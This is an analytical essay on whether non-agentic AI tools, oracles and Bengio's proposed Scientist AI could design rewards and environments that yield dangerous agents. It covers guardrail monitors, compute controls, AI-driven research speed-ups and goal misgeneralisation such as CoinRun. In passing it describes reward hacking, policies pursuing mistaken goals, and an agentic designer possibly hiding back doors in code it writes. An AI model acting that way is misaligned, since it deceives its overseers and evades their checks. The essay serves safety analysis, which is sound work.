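This modest claim leaves open how much such a system would help and whether the same agents would have appeared without it. The argument doesn't seem to appear in exactly this form in any single text, but its parts come from a debate that goes back to 2012.

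### Tool AI and the first objections

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He argued, among other things, that the institute neglected the difference between tools and agents. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it.

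Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that work in two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then shows the user that action, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, while an agent carries out the action.

Karnofsky found this reassuring, because programmers who can separate the steps can leave out the second one. But anyone who has the tool then needs only to add that step to get an agent. Karnofsky also proposed using tools to test a utility function (a numerical statement of what an agent should value) before anyone put it into an agent.

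Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), written for the institute, argued that a powerful adviser would be much harder to build safely than it sounds. One example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. An adviser that improved on humanity's best solutions would have to do original computer science and write its own code. If so, a question-answering system strong enough to be worth building would sometimes answer with programs, and these could include reward functions, which are fairly short programs.

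Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the answers. If an adviser names a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may have no way to confirm how the protein folds. Reward code is easier to read, but reading it reveals little about the policy it will produce. For example, Opus 5's eight rewards for pressing a button all passed the coding checks, but the results of the policies trained with them varied widely.

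### Pressure to turn tools into agents

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) gives two reasons people would not be content with tools. One is speed. If a person's approval takes half the time needed for each decision, improving everything else can at most double the speed.

Choosing actions also helps a system learn. A system can learn more from the same number of training examples if it chooses the examples, how long to train, or how to arrange a neural network. Branwen offers a short proof that agents are never less intelligent than tools, because an agent can always decide to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. It also does not cover safety, which was Karnofsky's reason for preferring tools.

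Branwen argues that tools alone are limited by their data. A recording of random robot-arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, so a tool trained on it could not learn to grip. An agent can try its best guess, see what happens and try again. Eureka avoids this limit because its script does the trial and error outside the language model. There are therefore more options than the two Branwen contrasts, a tool with a fixed set of data and an agent that explores.

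*Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool's answers can create pressure to turn it into an agent. When someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. Such a plan seems more likely in response to an open-ended request than to a request for reward code for a walking robot.

Steve Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019), used the argument about competition to defend oracles, which are systems that only answer questions. Byrnes asked whether people should stop at oracles if they found a way to make them honest. Byrnes argued that people will always be tempted to build something more powerful and less safe, so at some point a rule has to stop them. A rule that AI may only put pixels on a screen is easier to check than a rule about how cautious an agent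 must be. Byrnes also expected a bigger technical barrier between an oracle and a dangerous agent than between a safe agent and a dangerous one, since a rogue employee could delete the safe agent's restraints.

Reward code fully satisfies the pixel rule. Byrnes suggested asking an oracle how to design a safe agent. The only remaining barrier is the work of running the design, and Byrnes was unsure how high the barrier would be, or whether there would be one. In 2022 Byrnes added a note to the post saying that it contained errors and no longer reflected the author's thinking.

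### Agents as products of AI development

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed a different picture of advanced AI, called Comprehensive AI Services. In this picture, general intelligence can be a growing collection of services rather than a single agent. Each service performs a limited task, and one of those tasks is developing new services. AI research divides into jobs such as designing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and laying out chips, none of which requires a system with aims of its own. Drexler describes general-purpose agents that modify themselves as "products—not components—of AI development systems".

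This comes close to the first premise, and Drexler accepted that people could use the same services to build autonomous, self-modifying agents that threaten humanity. Drexler argued that nobody needs such agents to get the benefits of AI, which is a reason not to build them but doesn't prevent anyone from doing so. In a later update, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler wrote that dangerous agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably", and that language models had made general agents more accessible than he had expected in the original report.

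Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs*, also from 2019, proposes building such a development process on purpose. An AI-generating algorithm would produce general AI by learning to do three jobs that researchers now do by hand: designing the network, designing the learning algorithm and creating the training environments. Clune later co-wrote OMNI-EPIC, which attempts the last of these.

Clune's main evidence that non-agentic AI could produce agents is evolution. Natural selection has no goals, yet it produced animals that pursue food, mates and status. This is good evidence that a process without goals can produce agents that have them, but because evolution took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, it is a poor guide to the resources AI would need.

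### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed recent plan for a non-agentic system, called Scientist AI. The system would combine a world model, which generates theories to explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that a possible answer to a question is right.

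Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and a range of possible actions. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals and a very narrow range of actions. It would answer each question with no memory of earlier ones. Ideally, each question would also have a single correct probability, so the system could not choose an answer for its effects.

They acknowledge that a user could turn this system into an agent. A program would repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer and include the result in the next question. They propose using a second copy of the system as a guardrail, which would estimate the probability that an answer will lead to harm and block the answer if it exceeds a threshold. They also say that technical measures alone cannot remove the risk, and that laws and treaties are needed too.

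Bengio and colleagues also intend Scientist AI to help build agents. Researchers would ask it whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to make one, perhaps to defend against a dangerous agent that someone else had built. Bengio and colleagues prefer a non-agentic assistant for this because an agent with its own aims might hide back doors in the code. The four-premise argument leaves out this advantage. Using a designer without goals removes that risk, though it cannot guarantee that the resulting agent is safe.

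Scientist AI could, in principle, be used to design rewards without writing any itself. For example, a simple program could generate 400 candidate rewards and get Scientist AI's estimate of the probability that a policy trained with each one will succeed in 90% of episodes. A script would then train a policy with the reward that has the highest estimate. Scientist AI would only give honest forecasts, and the script would select the reward. This would work only if the forecasts were accurate. The uneven results of Opus 5's button-pressing rewards suggest that current models are not very good at predicting which of their own rewards will work.

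### An adviser at every step, or only at the start

The program that repeatedly queries Scientist AI about what to do needs a new answer before every action, so the agent stops if the operator cuts off the answers. A guardrail can also inspect each action before the program carries it out.

Switching off the model that wrote a reward does not stop a policy already trained on it. A guardrail would have only one chance to block the reward, before training, and would have to predict how the policy will behave after millions of practice steps. The reward's text may not reveal problems such as the package-throwing that Eureka's search produced.

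Much of the early debate concerned an AI adviser that stays involved. The case for relying on guardrails is weaker when the AI designs an agent's training, unless the guardrail also tests the finished policy. Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI to evaluate an agent's policy during training and to check its actions after deployment, but the people running the training would have to agree to this.

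### What people still have to supply

Whether the language models that now design rewards and environments pursue outcomes depends on how agency is defined and how their developers trained them. Even if a single call to a language model counts as non-agentic, it supplies only part of what training an agent requires.

| System | What the model supplied | What people supplied | How the model worked |
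|---|---|---|---|
| ELLM | suggestions of goals | reward formula, verbs, scene descriptions, game | continued a text |
| Eureka | reward code | task, simulator, fitness function, learning algorithm | one reply at a time, inside a scripted loop |
| Dreaming in Code | levels and their goals | game engine, list of achievements, learning algorithm | one reply at a time, inside a scripted loop |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | databases, tools, tasks, graders | task categories, learning algorithm | ran programs over many steps |

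The pattern in the table is awkward for the argument, because the model closest to a pure predictor, the one in ELLM, contributed the least. DeepSeek's coding agent produced almost complete environments, but a system that runs programs, reads the results and rewrites its work is hard to describe as non-agentic. The pattern may only reflect what researchers have tried. Instead of using an agent, a script could ask a model for a database, then the tools, then a grader, and run the tests itself.

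The parts that people supply are also not a large obstacle, since PPO and many simulators are free to download. A hand-written measure of success is sometimes unnecessary, as BIRD's recipe without a benchmark score showed.

A better objection is that most of the resulting policies are narrow. Eurekaverse's robot can only cross difficult ground, and Dreaming in Code's policy plays only one game. Neither could threaten anyone outside its own setting. The agents with the broadest abilities are language agents, which were already capable language models before they practised in any generated environment. Producing agents of that kind therefore requires a model trained on an enormous amount of human text, in addition to rewards and environments.

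The argument can still work with this correction, because learning to predict text is a known method that uses a fixed set of data and does not require an agentic designer. Drexler's update makes the related point that models have acquired broad knowledge of the world with little or no practice at acting in it. The revised premise is that generated designs, a pretrained model and known algorithms are together enough to train a capable agent. DeepSeek's gains on outside tests of tool use support this premise, though it is unclear whether its designer was an agent.

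"Enough computing power" also needs a limit, because the premise is trivial without one. A reward program of 100 words, each chosen from a vocabulary of 50, has 50¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10¹⁷⁰. With unlimited computing power, a script could train a policy with every version and keep the best, without a language model. The language model shortens the search enough to make it practical.

### Whether someone will run the training

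The third premise is already true for ordinary agents. Researchers have used model-written designs to train agents, including robot dogs and office assistants. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2012 that most software acts without asking for a person's approval, as when a computer reallocates its memory or a car adjusts its fuel mix. Competition also encourages companies to build agents. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Drexler, who had argued that general agents offer no compelling advantage over services, later thought that people would probably build them anyway.

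Someone would still have to decide to train a dangerous agent, or make a series of careless decisions that led to one, and governments and companies can influence such decisions. Karnofsky made this reply in 2012, arguing that a programmer who releases a powerful agent to gain an advantage over rivals is already ignoring ordinary caution, so the remedy is security that prevents such releases.

Computing power is the obvious thing to control because it is the only ingredient of training that nobody can write as text. A commenter on Byrnes's post proposes tracking sales of advanced chips, which come from only a few factories, and looking for the heavy electricity use of large data centres. One drawback, the commenter adds, is that restrictions could leave a large stock of unused computing power, and progress might be sudden once someone used it for AI.

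Controls on computing power would miss small projects, because no government could monitor every run the size of Eurekaverse's, which took eight graphics processors about a day. A general language agent needs far more computing power, mostly to train the underlying model. The controls therefore match the danger fairly well for now, since runs too small to notice tend to produce narrow policies. But someone who downloads an open model skips the stage that needs the most computing power, and further training needs much less.

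People disagree about what this implies for work on non-agentic systems. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that language models used as tools could accelerate progress once agents arrive, because the agents could draw on planning abilities that already exist. It considers restricting agents and promoting tools, but also the reverse, on the grounds that people will build agents anyway and it is better if they do so before the tools become too powerful. The second response gives up on controlling agents, which would be a mistake if that control were feasible. It is also less relevant now that developers train the same models to work as agents.

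*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* points out that anyone who could build a safe agent could probably use the same methods to build an unsafe one. The danger that somebody will do so therefore exists under every plan and is hardly a reason to avoid tools in particular. The four-premise argument defeats the claim that non-agentic AI is enough for safety. A critic who thinks non-agentic AI is a worse choice than the alternatives would also have to show that an answer-only system makes dangerous agents easier to produce than a well-behaved agent of similar ability would. Byrnes expected the well-behaved agent to make them easier to produce.

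### How a policy can learn the wrong goal

The fourth premise rests partly on the fact that PPO receives only the reward values. A designer with no goals of its own can write a reward for stacking blocks or for knocking them over, because the person making the request supplies the goal.

But the policy may not learn that goal either. Drexler notes that a trained policy receives no reward when people use it. Reward shapes the policy's behaviour in training situations, and what it does in other situations depends on how that behaviour generalises.

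Suppose the goal square in the key-and-door task is always in the bottom right corner. Let R pay 1 for reaching the goal square, and let R′ pay 1 for reaching the bottom right corner. In every training episode, the two give the same rewards at the same steps, so the returns are equal:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = r′₀ + γr′₁ + γ²r′₂ + …

The learning algorithm therefore makes the same changes to the policy under R as under R′. Nothing in training distinguishes a policy that looks for the goal square from one that heads for the corner. If someone later moves the goal, the second policy will open the door, walk to the empty corner and stop there.

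Bengio and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation as learning a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training and safety testing but not in later use. It can happen even when the reward is correct, unlike reward hacking, in which the policy scores well on a faulty reward. A policy with a misgeneralised goal is still skilled when conditions change, but it scores badly on the reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a policy on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the policy often ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skills but was using them to reach the wrong place. Placing the coin at random in a small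 share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

The remedy puts much of the responsibility on whoever designs the environments. A language model that writes thousands of varied levels could remove coincidences like the one in CoinRun. But it could also repeat a pattern in all of them, such as always putting the exit opposite the entrance, and a person who reads a few levels might not notice. No experiment seems to have compared how often the problem occurs in model-written and human-written environments.

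"Goal" may be too strong a word for what the CoinRun policy learned. A tendency to move right explains its behaviour equally well and is not dangerous. The concern is that a more capable system could make the same kind of error about something more important. The counterargument is that designers can limit a task's time and resources, so that even a policy with a mistaken goal has little reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Drexler relies on such limits, but the designer has to include them and the policy has to learn them, and CoinRun shows that a policy may not learn what its designer intended.

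The premise is therefore right that a designer's lack of goals gives no assurance about the trained agent. It goes too far if it means that the choice of designer makes no difference. Someone who asks a non-agentic system for a reward function still has to worry about a mistaken request, a flawed reward and a policy that generalises badly, but not about a designer adding its own aims.

### Contributing and speeding up

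A system can contribute to something without making it happen sooner. How much time a designer saves depends on how much of a project consists of design. If design takes a fraction f of the time and a model makes it s times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. When design takes 30% of the time and becomes ten times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of 1.37. Even instant designs would raise that only to 1.43, because the training, testing and repairs take as long as before.

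For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system made an important component of Gemini's training 23% faster in 2025. The company reported that this reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%, which is about what the formula gives for a component that accounts for 5% of the total.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind looked for an overall speed-up in its research and found no significant one, according to ixbt.com's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), which summarises results from a safety report on the model Gemini 4 Argon. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code. The share of code changes that agents handled entirely rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, but people still had to contribute to the rest. People also chose the research directions, planned experiments and worked out why training had gone wrong.

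That conclusion rests on a survey of 12 senior staff and an index of Gemini's performance on 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, compared with 0.091 before. This 30% increase in the monthly rate was not statistically significant, but a few months of results can't distinguish a real increase of that size from chance. The report is therefore weak evidence against a moderate speed-up and better evidence against a dramatic one. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

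By late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was giving AI more of the credit, telling the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to develop their successors, was driving the recent gains (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). According to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, he did not explain how the company applies the technique, and he also attributed much of the improvement to investments and decisions made six or seven months earlier.

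The two accounts are compatible. The October figures run only to September, and Google released more models after that. AI can also contribute to every new model without raising the overall pace if each advance is harder than the last. But the chief executive of a company competing for customers has reason to stress progress, and claims made in an interview without figures are not enough to overturn a measurement, even an imprecise one.

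Neither account contains much about non-agentic systems. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026) reports that AI agents now control part of the computing power set aside for Gemini, and that in some parts of the research, models test hypotheses and train experimental models on their own. If that work has sped up progress, agents are at least partly responsible. Google DeepMind has not published a separate figure for models that only answer questions or write code on request.

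### If people had written the designs

Comparing model-written designs with human-written ones is the closest thing to a direct test, and on robots and games the difference is often small. With the same randomisation, DrEureka's reward and a human-written one led to almost the same walking speed. On Craftax, hand-written rules did almost as well as the best curriculum written by a language model. So without the language models, these agents would have existed in much the same form, but people would have had to spend longer making them.

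There are exceptions. GPT-4's revision of a human reward made a large difference on the kettle task, and nobody had designed a reward for walking on a yoga ball before DrEureka. But these comparisons use existing human designs, not what the same people might have achieved with another month and hundreds of training runs.

For language agents, the main difference is quantity. If an expert needs two days to build an environment like one of DeepSeek's, all 1,827 would take about 3,650 working days, which a team of 100 could finish in under two months. Companies already pay for work on that scale, so model-written environments probably saved DeepSeek money and some weeks. But at one hour each, the 800,000 programming tasks used to train Qwen3-Coder-Next would take about 435 people a full year, and few developers would pay for that. However, some of those tasks came from inserting bugs into working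 code, which an ordinary program can also do.
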